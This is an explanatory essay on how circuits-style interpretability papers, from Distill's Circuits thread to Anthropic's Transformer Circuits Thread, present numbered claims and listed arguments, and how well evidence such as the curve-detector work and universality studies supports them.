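# How circuits-style papers changed the way mechanistic interpretability research is written

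## What circuits-style papers are and how they are written

Circuits-style papers are research reports on the inner workings of neural networks, written in the style of two online series: the Circuits articles that the journal Distill published in 2020 and 2021, and the Transformer Circuits Thread, which the AI company Anthropic has run on its own website since December 2021. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Their writers habitually number their claims, list their arguments one at a time, say how confident they are, and publish failures and unfinished results. These habits spread along with the research, which raises the question of whether they improved the field's evidence or mainly made its papers easier to read.

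### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (a number adjusted during training), and adds up the results. In a common design, it then outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is called the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is high.

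Some neurons respond to things a person can name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the Distill series, describes a family of them in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. These neurons fire at curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and hardly respond to straight lines or sharp corners. Each prefers a different orientation, so when a researcher rotates a picture of a curve, one neuron stops firing as the next one starts.

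These papers use the word "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve at a given orientation, that a neuron or a direction in a layer's activations responds to. A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 times the activation of one plus 0.8 times the activation of another. Researchers need directions because many neurons don't match any one nameable thing. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires at cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and consider them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers can't examine separately.

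A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, which researchers study as one small computation. Curve neurons show why this is useful, because a person can read a procedure for detecting curves from their weights. Much of their input comes from cruder curve neurons earlier in the network. A 5-by-5 grid of weights links a crude neuron to a full one, with one weight for each position in a small patch. Where the two neurons respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with weights near zero or below on either side. A bit of curve at any point on that arc therefore raises the later neuron's activation, while crude neurons of the opposite orientation lower it. Neurons for circles and spirals in turn take input from the curve neurons.

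Besides reading weights, researchers gather evidence by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. For example, they might set the curve neurons to zero and check whether the circle neurons still fire. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related but stronger intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it normally completes with "Austin", and forced the features for Dallas to negative values. The model then named the capitals of other states.

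### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill opened its Circuits thread in March 2020 and told readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one, which was roughly the plan. The natural subject for an article was therefore a single circuit or a small family of features, which is very small by the standards of machine learning. So the journal invited short articles, interspersed with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and set up an open Slack channel for discussion. The editors called the format an experiment and acknowledged that it might turn out to be terrible. The thread had reached nine articles by April 2021.

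Three months later, the journal went on hiatus. Its volunteer editors were burnt out, having often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. They had also come to doubt that a journal was the right way to publish, and argued that most papers would do better self-published (Distill, 2021).

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, had meanwhile moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where his new team published its own papers on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On the thread's home page, the team credits the Distill series as its inspiration and explains that it would previously have submitted such articles to Distill. No journal editor or referee reviewed the new papers, so any checking had to come from colleagues beforehand and readers afterwards, which makes the way the papers were written more important.

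The new thread also moved from image classifiers to transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each. Components called attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. In the thread's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that one can separate which tokens a head takes information from and what information it takes. They studied toy models with at most two layers, which contained only attention heads. GPT-3, a full-sized language model of the time, had 96 layers and alternated attention with blocks of ordinary neurons. The team had made much less progress on those blocks, and called this "a major weakness of our work" in the paper.

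Neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, too. The thread's best-known answer to this problem is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximately reconstruct a layer's activations as a mixture of features. There are usually far more features than neurons in the layer, but only a few features are active on any given input.

Researchers usually want such a tool because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The hypothesis is contested. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata, who was second author on *Zoom In*, argues that he and much of the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks one often-cited neuron,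 which fires at foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, detects pointy objects. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is unconvinced. He worries that a researcher may make sense of some of what a neuron does and still have no guarantee of the complete picture.

Anthropic's thread is still going, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the company's interpretability team has shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks towards work it expects to help AI safety now or within about 18 months.

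### A field without agreed standards

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they thought interpretability lacked a paradigm, in the sense used by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Researchers did not agree on what the objects of study were, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. They even disagreed about whether neurons detect meaningful things. Some found it almost trivial that they do, while others held that networks respond mainly to texture and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistakes. People on both sides had trouble stating their views because they had no clear words for the difference between a detector of some object and a detector of a texture that usually comes with it.

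In their March 2024 note *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn still considered it debatable whether features are a sensible way to think about a model at all. A year later, Lindsey and colleagues called the field pre-paradigmatic.

How, then, should anyone judge a paper? *Zoom In* compares three models. Researchers with a background in deep learning often want a benchmark, a standard test that gives every interpretability method a score. Researchers from human–computer interaction may prefer user studies, which try out a method on the people who are supposed to benefit from it. Olah and colleagues did not dismiss either, but they observed that the field's evaluations tended to ask whether a method is useful, and much less often whether anyone is learning true statements about the network. (A method could do well on the first count and badly on the second: an explanation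 can help people and be wrong.)

"Zoom In" takes natural science as its model for interpretability research. A researcher studies the network as a biologist studies an organism, making empirical claims that are falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show them wrong. Robustly true claims about an entire network are very hard to establish, so the paper proposes studying tiny pieces of it. Claims about a circuit are easy to test, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. For example, deleting the arc of positive weights in the curve circuit should make the later neuron respond much less to curves, and the explanation is wrong if the response stays the same.

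The drawback of circuits-style work is its narrow scope. Many of the circuits studied have fewer than a dozen features. Olah and colleagues thought that statements about a model's behaviour could, with enough effort, be broken down into statements about circuits, but in 2020 they only hoped this was true and had not demonstrated it.

Falsifiability requires only that a claim could fail a test. It doesn't determine how many tests a claim should pass before publication, what kind of tests they should be, or who should run them. For this, Olah and colleagues drew on the older field of neuroscience. They wrote that their evidence on the curve neurons seemed to meet that field's standards as they understood them.

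### The six conventions

A style of writing developed around this choice. It has six main conventions. Several are older than the Circuits articles, and few papers use all six.

1. Numbered claims: the authors set a general statement apart from the text and label it, as *Zoom In* does with three claims about features, circuits and their recurrence across models, so that others can cite, test or reject it by name.
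2. Arguments listed one by one: each piece of evidence for a claim gets its own label and its own short paragraph.
3. Stated degrees of confidence: the authors grade how strongly the evidence supports a claim.
4. Open questions, limits and negative results: Lindsey and colleagues, for example, report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
5. Margin notes, glossaries, change logs and printed comments: definitions, asides, corrections and outside criticism appear alongside the main text.
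6. Informal research notes: short reports such as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, which opens with the series' usual request to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Readability, checkability and the standard of evidence

Conventions like these could improve a paper in three ways that are easy to confuse. Readability is how easily a reader can find and understand what a paper says. Checkability is how easily an outsider can match each claim to its evidence and test it. The standard of evidence is the kind and amount of support a field requires before researchers assert or accept a claim.

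Suppose a team has studied an image network and writes, in the middle of a long paragraph, "Unit 212 exhibited preferential activation under periodic luminance structure." They mean that neuron 212 detects stripes. Their evidence is that the twenty photographs that activate the neuron most strongly all show stripes. They publish neither the photographs nor the network.

If the team then moves the sentence to its own line and rewords it as "Claim 1: Neuron 212 detects stripes," readers can find and understand it quickly. The paper is otherwise no better, because there are still only twenty photographs and they are still on the team's own disk.

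If the team leaves the clumsy sentence buried where it was but puts the network online, along with the twenty photographs and the script that selected them, the paper is no easier to read. The team's evidence is also as weak as before, but other people can now check how weak it is. A persistent outsider can run the network on other pictures and might discover that neuron 212 fires nearly as strongly at honeycombs.

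To isolate the standard of evidence, suppose the sentence is clumsy and the files are private again, but the team works in a field that won't accept twenty photographs as enough evidence that a neuron detects zebras. Before making the claim, they have to look at pictures that excite the neuron weakly as well as strongly, and test it on drawings of stripes and of near misses such as honeycombs and chessboards. They also have to ablate the neuron and show that the network gets worse at recognising zebras but not horses. The claim survives these tests, and they publish it in the same clumsy sentence. It is still hard to read and outsiders still can't check it, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

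Olah and Jermyn warn that a precisely measured metric may fail to track the property researchers care about, so more measurement alone would not have been enough. A field's standard rises when other researchers come to expect these tests and stop believing papers that leave them out, not when a single careful team applies them to its own work.

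## Numbered claims

Numbered claims are the first of the six conventions. A numbered claim is a labelled general statement that authors present as true or probably true, whether or not their paper proves it.

Numbered claims resemble three other kinds of statement in research papers but serve a different purpose. If the team studying the stripe-detecting neuron writes "We studied neuron 212 and release our code", that is a contribution, which many machine-learning papers list at the end of the introduction. It reports what the team did, so nobody else's experiment on neurons can show it to be false. "Neuron 212 also fires at drawings of stripes" is a hypothesis under test if the team then shows the neuron some drawings and reports the result. It is a preregistered prediction if, before running the test, the team files it with a third party and writes down which result would count against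 it. "Claim 1: image networks contain stripe detectors" is a numbered claim. The team has looked at one network, is generalising well beyond it, and leaves other people to work out what would prove the claim wrong.

### Schwann's cells

Olah and colleagues modelled the list of claims in *Zoom In* on one from cell biology. They reprint three claims that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839: the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things; it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms; and cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still teach versions of the first two, but the third was wrong, since new cells come from the division of existing ones.

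The mistake is part of why Olah and colleagues chose the example. They saw a lot of value in stating a strong version of something one may believe, even if it might be false. Schwann's list makes that look sensible, because he kept his claims separate and later biologists could reject the one about crystals and keep the others. But people remember Schwann because most of his list held up. Other scientists of his century must have published confident lists that were entirely wrong, and textbook writers have no reason to reprint those. The example shows that a strong, partly false list can serve a field well, but not how often that happens.

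Olah and colleagues then give their own three, under a heading that calls them speculative:

1. Features: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks." They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Circuits: weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can rigorously study and understand these too.
3. Universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

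"Zoom In" acknowledges that others had already suggested ideas similar to its claims about features and universality. It also says that circuits research would continue if the universality claim were false, though it would become a different kind of research. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and consult it for each new network. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

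### Fact and advice in the same sentence

Olah and colleagues intend the claims both as empirical claims about what neural networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. They are candid about this, but the dual meaning makes the claims much harder to test.

Suppose somebody finds that a network stores the days of the week as seven points around a circle, a shape that no single direction captures. The finding is a counterexample to "features correspond to directions" if that claim is a statement of fact, but it barely matters if the claim is advice, because a defender could fairly reply that directions may still be the most convenient way to look at everything else in the network. Refuting the advice would require showing that different advice works better, by comparing research that starts from features with research that starts from something else, a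 comparison *Zoom In* doesn't make.

The wording also makes the claim harder to refute. A chemist who calls atoms indivisible has to retract the claim when a physicist splits one. But if a researcher splits a dog-head feature into left-facing and right-facing dog heads, the pieces are also features, so the claim stands. "Can be understood" is similarly hard to refute, because a neuron that baffles everyone shows only that nobody has understood it yet.

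The essay's glossary contains a more testable version of the claim. It defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a rule that turns each input into a single number. A *meaningful* feature is one that genuinely responds to a property that can be put into words, and the claim is that the features in neural networks are typically meaningful. A sceptic could draw neurons at random and check whether most of them respond to something nameable. If most didn't, the claim could still be true, because it also covers directions, and a layer with a few hundred neurons has infinitely many of those.

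### Unequal support

The list presents all three claims in the same flat present tense, although the evidence for them in 2020 was very uneven.

To support their claim about features, Olah and colleagues worked through three cases in InceptionV1. They gave seven arguments that the curve neurons detect curves. They said the same techniques, with some tweaking, work for high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons that respond when one side of their image patch holds fine detail and the other side a coarse or blurry pattern. These detectors seem to help the network find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. The third case was a neuron that detects dog heads at any angle. Three cases are far from enough to show that features are "typically meaningful", and for that broader claim Olah and colleagues relied on their report that thousands of hours of studying neurons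 had convinced them, which readers can't check.

"Zoom In" also supports the circuits claim with worked examples. Besides the curve circuit, it traces dog-head detection through four layers. The network has one pathway for left-facing heads and a mirrored one for right-facing heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either. In another circuit, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads that car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Reading weights this way provides real evidence, but all of it came from one network, and the paper left the obvious test of the dog circuit, editing its weights, to a later article.

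"Zoom In" describes its evidence for universality as only "anecdotal". It reports a couple of low-level features, such as curve and high-low frequency detectors, in several image networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. It says researchers should ideally characterise several features, show that those features form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. Correlated activations aren't enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector fire on many of the same images.

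Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, responded quickly. A post recommending the essay praised the claims as specific, concrete and testable, and argued that discovering a new circuit becomes legitimate science once researchers have established that networks contain meaningful features and circuits. One commenter, who had not yet read the essay, offered very deep image networks as evidence against the claims. Another worried that researchers might become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5%. A third replied with a test: rebuild the part you understand, leave out the rest, and see how much worse the network performs. This test is more precise than any of the three numbered claims, none of which specifies how much of a network features and circuits are expected to explain.

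### Universality: counting neurons

Of the three claims, universality had the least evidence and was probably the easiest to quantify. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) restate the claims in their introduction and derive from them a strategy of finding the important features by looking for the ones that recur.

The experiment's setup favoured universality, because the researchers compared five copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with the same architecture and training data. The copies differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random numbers that training starts from. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through all five. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most closely, and averaged those four correlations. They then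 repeated the search after randomly mixing together the neurons in each layer, to measure how well neurons match when individual neurons have no special role, and subtracted this baseline from the first average. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.85, with a baseline of 0.25, would have an excess correlation of 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they admit there is no principled choice of cut-off.

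In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The figure was 4.16% for the small GPT-2 and 1.26% for Pythia-160M, a model from another family. The neurons that passed usually had a plain meaning. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron fired at the letter on its own and, more weakly, at tokens beginning with it. Another neuron fired almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma.

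The claim that "analogous features form across models" doesn't specify how many features must recur. Over a thousand neurons did, which is enough if the claim means that some features recur, but 1.3% is far too few if it means that most do. A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that the universal neurons emerge early in training and mostly stay universal, and that ablating them affects the model's predictions more than ablating other neurons does. In toy networks that learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, the evidence on universality is mixed and disputed.

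It is also unclear what to count. Gurnee and colleagues took their low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. Cammarata's working hypothesis of October 2026, that neurons are much cleaner than the field has supposed, suggests the opposite. Both views are compatible with the claim about features, which allows a feature to be a single neuron or a mixture of many.

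### A prediction about brains

*Zoom In* also contains something closer to a real prediction in its discussion of universality. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks could be used to predict a feature that biologists didn't know about and then found. Curve detectors couldn't provide that evidence, because neuroscientists had already discovered them in the animal visual cortex, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the Distill series, points out. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

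Ding, Tran and colleagues found something like them in mice. They published the work as a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), and then in a journal as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to any picture, which let them search far more images than they could show a mouse. For each neuron they generated 20 pictures that differed from one another as much as possible, while the network still predicted at least 85% of the neuron's response to its single best picture. The next day they showed the pictures to the same mice. The real neurons responded at about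 75% of the level of their best picture, somewhat below the prediction but well above their response to control pictures.

Many neurons divide their patch of the visual field into two parts. One part responds best to a fixed pattern, while the other responds to any piece of a certain texture, however the experimenters shift it. In about three quarters of the 1,200 neurons in one analysis, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds, replaced bird and background with stripes of different widths and angles, and used their network to predict which images would excite each neuron most. For 99.1% of the neurons, that image contained a boundary. Simulations of the two textbook types of visual neuron mostly preferred plain stripes. Ding and colleagues write that the two-part arrangement closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors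 in artificial networks.

The result is striking, but "extremely strong" still seems to overstate it. *Zoom In* made its suggestion in brackets and didn't name a species, a brain area or a share of neurons, so many different findings could have matched it. The match is also partial, because tolerance for shifted textures is central to the mouse finding but isn't part of how *Zoom In* describes the detectors. Ding and colleagues drew the parallel in their discussion section and had not set out to test universality. The evidence for the preference for boundaries comes from the artificial stand-in, which is itself an image network and might share the biases of other image networks, although the test in live mice makes this less of a worry for the pictures behind the two-part finding. Anthropic's interpretability team was more enthusiastic, writing in the May 2023 issue of *Circuits Updates*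 that discoveries in artificial networks had begun to foreshadow results in neuroscience, and that the parallels seemed like evidence for a very strong version of universality.

### Circuits: understood, but how uniquely?

The first half of the circuits claim, that weights connect features, is close to true by construction. The second half, that researchers can rigorously understand the resulting circuits, could be wrong.

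Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with large weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. They guessed that it adjusts the model's confidence through the final rescaling step before the prediction. When they increased its activation to test this, the predictions spread over more tokens, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. In some cases a higher activation had the opposite effect, so they concluded that the mechanism may be more complicated.

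A growing list of such examples supports the claim that "some circuits can be understood", which few people now dispute. Two later results cast doubt on "rigorously". A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2024 uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the published circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs of the kind it is supposed to handle. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues studied toy models small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that several structurally different circuits could satisfy the field's criteria at once. Two researchers could therefore each stop at a different circuit and believe the job was done.

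Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the circuit-tracing method that Anthropic published in 2025 on a mechanism that is already understood, so its results can be checked against the known answer. *Zoom In* gives no criterion for when a circuit counts as understood, except that someone who understands it should be able to predict what changing the weights will do.

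### Are features the right unit?

In the May 2023 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team conceded that they didn't really know what a feature is, even though their whole research agenda depended on features. They had found several definitions unsatisfying, and suggested defining features as the parts in the simplest breakdown of a model's activations. To look for that breakdown, a researcher tries lists of features of different lengths and measures how much information it takes to write down each list and use it to describe the activations. On synthetic data with a known number of features, the measurements had a visible kink at that number. The same kink in a real network would be significant evidence that the network contains real features.

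In the same note, the Anthropic team said that nobody knew whether features correspond to directions, but they reported an encouraging test. Li and colleagues had trained a language model on the moves of Othello games. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but apparently not by looking along directions, which should have worked if the claim was right. Nanda then found the directions. They marked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas Li and colleagues had looked for black and white. The Anthropic team thought this was perhaps the strongest evidence yet by the standard of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns credit by surviving a test it looked likely to fail. This is only one case, but the claim that features "correspond to directions" was specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike the claim that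 they are the "fundamental unit".

Sparse autoencoders then allowed researchers to ask whether a network has one correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model's activations, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched features across each pair to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its match passed a fixed threshold. The two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per autoencoder, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other run, and many of these had good interpretations.

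Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. However, their figures depend on the type of autoencoder. An older type gave more stable features, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this type with fewer features found over 90% in common. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating one autoencoder's output as the complete list, but weaker evidence that no such list exists, because imperfect autoencoders would also give different results if there were one.

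Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) set out to defend that second possibility in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start by writing a model's internal representation of a text x as a sum, f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …, in which each a is a direction, such as the one for cats, and each z measures how strongly the text has that property. For any one text, almost all the z's are zero. They prove that if such a description exists and the texts are varied enough, it is the only efficient one. Any shorter list of directions that still describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many of them for some text. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. This person then needs a second word, meaning "without the pavement", to mention a tree alone.

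The proof can't show that real models fit the formula, so Peng and colleagues derive three numbered predictions and test them on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They train autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features.

- P1: many features in a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in the size-4,096 autoencoders had a match in all five larger sizes.
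- P2: autoencoders that learn from different collections of text should share many features. Pairs shared 26–59%, against at most 15%, and mostly none, for an older statistical method.
- P3: a broad feature that splits into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows should come back once the autoencoder is large enough. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, autoencoders recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and in some cases the broad feature did vanish and return.

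The theory also fits part of what Paulo and Belrose found. It predicts that autoencoders find the most common features first, and the features that fired most often in their experiment tended to be the ones every seed found. The fit is loose, since many features that only one seed found also fired often. Embedding models are also a narrow test of a theory of language models, and "many" in P1 is no more exact than the claims in *Zoom In*. But P1 contradicts a common expectation among researchers that features are unstable and split as autoencoders grow. A result near zero would have refuted the theory, so 70% is some evidence for it.

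Peng and colleagues numbered their predictions and gave a measurement for each. *Zoom In* numbered its claims but didn't say how to measure them. Gurnee and colleagues were still able to use its universality claim as a target, but they had to choose the unit, measure, baseline and cut-off themselves before they could test it. Nobody has made similar choices for "fundamental unit". As the phrase stands, Cammarata's clean neurons and Peng and colleagues' atoms would both support the claim, and it is hard to name a result that wouldn't.

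## Arguments listed one by one

The seven arguments that Olah and colleagues gave for the curve neurons of InceptionV1 each rely on a different kind of observation, so a reader who distrusts one can cross it out and see what remains. (Anthropic's team later listed six arguments in the same way about components of language models called induction heads.)

Several of the seven arguments use classic methods from visual neuroscience. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 to take seriously that field's concern with tuning curves and families of related neurons. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as a stimulus changes.

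Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested the ten curve neurons of one layer in much more detail. They expected this to take a week and spent months on it. They also noticed that people who argue about whether a neuron "detects curves" may be arguing about different things, and separated four claims:

- Causality: the neurons respond to curves, and not to something that usually comes with curves.
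- Generality: they respond to many sorts of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together they cover every orientation.

An argument can be strong evidence for one of these and irrelevant to another.

### Four arguments from activations

The first argument is feature visualization, in which a computer starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, this reliably produced a curve, even when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. This counts against the idea that the neurons respond about equally to two unrelated things, or that they detect something merely correlated with curves, since a neuron that really detected clock hands should have produced clock hands. But the method finds only the images that activate a neuron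 most, so it could miss something else the neuron responds to weakly.

The second argument uses dataset examples to show which photographs make the neuron fire. *Curve Detectors* focuses on one neuron, which fires in about 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most strongly contain curves like the one in its visualization. Curves that are too flat or slightly rotated produce weaker responses. Curves rotated more than 45 degrees produce the most negative values, which the network then replaces with zero.

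Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. Strong activations matched his labels well, but they are rare. The neuron usually fires weakly or not at all, and most of the images that count as curves seemed to fall into that range too. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size. If a neuron fires at strength 1 on ninety images and at strength 100 on ten, the ten contribute 1,000 of the total 1,090. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activation.

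The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, with some justification. Cammarata had stared at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. When the team visualized which earlier neurons had made the curve neuron fire, many of the images labelled as having no curves turned out to contain subtle ones. Still, it is a little circular to correct a person's labels with pictures made from the network's own activations.

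Photographs have another weakness. Many of the images that activated this neuron most were of clocks, so a researcher who looked only at the top examples might have called it a clock detector. Synthetic examples, the third argument, address this because a drawn arc on a plain background has no dial or numerals. The team drew curves at many orientations and radii, and some drove the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded them off. However, researchers can only test shapes they think to draw. The drawings also exposed a flaw, since barely perceptible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

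The fourth argument is joint tuning. When researchers rotate photographs that excite a curve neuron, the neurons in the group fire in turn. Each neuron's response rises and falls in a bell shape around its preferred orientation. Ten unrelated detectors would be very unlikely to do this. However, the test starts from photographs that already excite a curve neuron, so it won't reveal other kinds of stimuli that might also excite one.

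*Zoom In* also overstated what joint tuning had shown. It described the neurons as tiling the full 360 degrees, but *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same network, repeated the test with drawn curves, and found additional curve features in several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double one, which shrank when Gorton strengthened the penalty that keeps features rarely active. The results suggest that the family claim was closer to true of directions than of single neurons, though Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey.

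### Three arguments from circuits

The remaining arguments depend on weights. The fifth, feature implementation, is that researchers can read a curve-detecting procedure from the arc of positive weights feeding the neuron. This explains how the neuron detects curves, while photographs can show only that it responds to them. It also limits what else could excite the neuron, since any other stimulus has to act through some of the same incoming weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing, though they admit that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, whose effects can add up.

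The sixth argument, feature use, is that later neurons, such as those for circles, use the curve neurons in the expected way, so the response to curves isn't an accident with no effect on the rest of the network. The curve neurons could still have other uses. They are also slightly excited by short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and *Curve Detectors* offers several explanations without settling on one. The response may come from the spokes of wheels, it may just be a convenient way to build a curve detector, or it may let the network use curve neurons to help detect fur. Helping to detect fur would be a second function, which would contradict the purity claim.

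For the last argument in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors, setting every weight by hand according to their understanding of the procedure. On drawn curves, the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a description that leaves out an essential step should produce neurons that don't work. The result shows that the procedure is sufficient to detect curves, but it doesn't by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that procedure, since different weights might give similar responses and a match on drawings doesn't guarantee a match on photographs.

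Olah and colleagues concluded from these arguments that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to curves at a different orientation, and that any other stimuli that make them fire are rare or cause weaker activations. They wrote that the arguments "don't fully exclude" a rare secondary case in which a curve neuron fires for a different kind of stimulus.

The hedge is justified, because all seven arguments could miss such a case. Optimised images show only what activates a neuron most, a sample of photographs can miss an uncommon stimulus, nobody would have thought to draw it, and the small weights that nobody understood could produce the neuron's response to it. "Rare" also means rare in ImageNet, the collection of photographs the team used. A stimulus that is rare there could be common in satellite images or X-rays.

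### When a list adds up

How much stronger seven arguments are than one depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a sceptic gives odds of 1 to 32, about a 3% chance, that a certain neuron detects curves. A researcher then reports a result that is 90% likely if the neuron detects curves and 45% likely if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the sceptic should multiply the odds by 0.90/0.45, or 2, which makes them 1 to 16.

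If seven such results are independent, the sceptic doubles the odds seven times, which multiplies them by 128. The odds that the neuron detects curves rise from 1 to 32 to 4 to 1, an 80% chance. The results are independent if, once someone knows whether the neuron detects curves, one result doesn't help them predict the next.

Now suppose that the researcher has run one experiment and described it in seven ways. The last six descriptions will agree with the first whether or not the neuron detects curves, so each of them multiplies the sceptic's odds by 1. The first multiplies them by 2, which brings the chance that the neuron detects curves to about 6%. Both researchers can publish a list of seven numbered arguments, and the two lists may look equally impressive.

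Real cases fall in between. If the seven results amounted to four independent ones, the factor would be 16 and the sceptic would end up with odds of 1 to 2, or about 33%.

The factors of 2 are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for the curve neurons. The real factors would also differ from claim to claim. For someone who doubts that curves excite the neuron at all, a drawn arc that drives it 24 standard deviations above average is much stronger evidence than a factor of 2 implies. But the same result is almost no evidence against the suspicion that the neuron also fires at some rare unrelated thing, because it would have come out the same either way. Most of the seven arguments are similarly weak evidence that the neuron responds only to curves, and listing many of them doesn't fix this, since seven independent factors of 1.05 multiply to only about 1.4.

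### What the seven arguments share

Several of the arguments rely on the same images. Joint tuning starts from dataset examples, so both arguments depend on the photographs in ImageNet. The team varied orientation and curvature in its drawings because those seemed to matter most in the photographs. It then tested the handwritten circuit on drawn curves, so if drawings are a poor guide to how the neurons respond to photographs, the arguments from the drawings and from the handwritten circuit are both weaker.

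Feature implementation and feature use both rest on the less obvious assumption that researchers already know what the neuron at the other end of a weight does. Without knowing this, they couldn't say that a weight connects a crude curve neuron to a full one, or a curve neuron to a circle neuron. According to *Curve Detectors*, researchers can usually tell what such a neuron does at a glance from feature visualizations and dataset examples. If they label neurons this way, any mistakes in the labels carry over into the circuit arguments.

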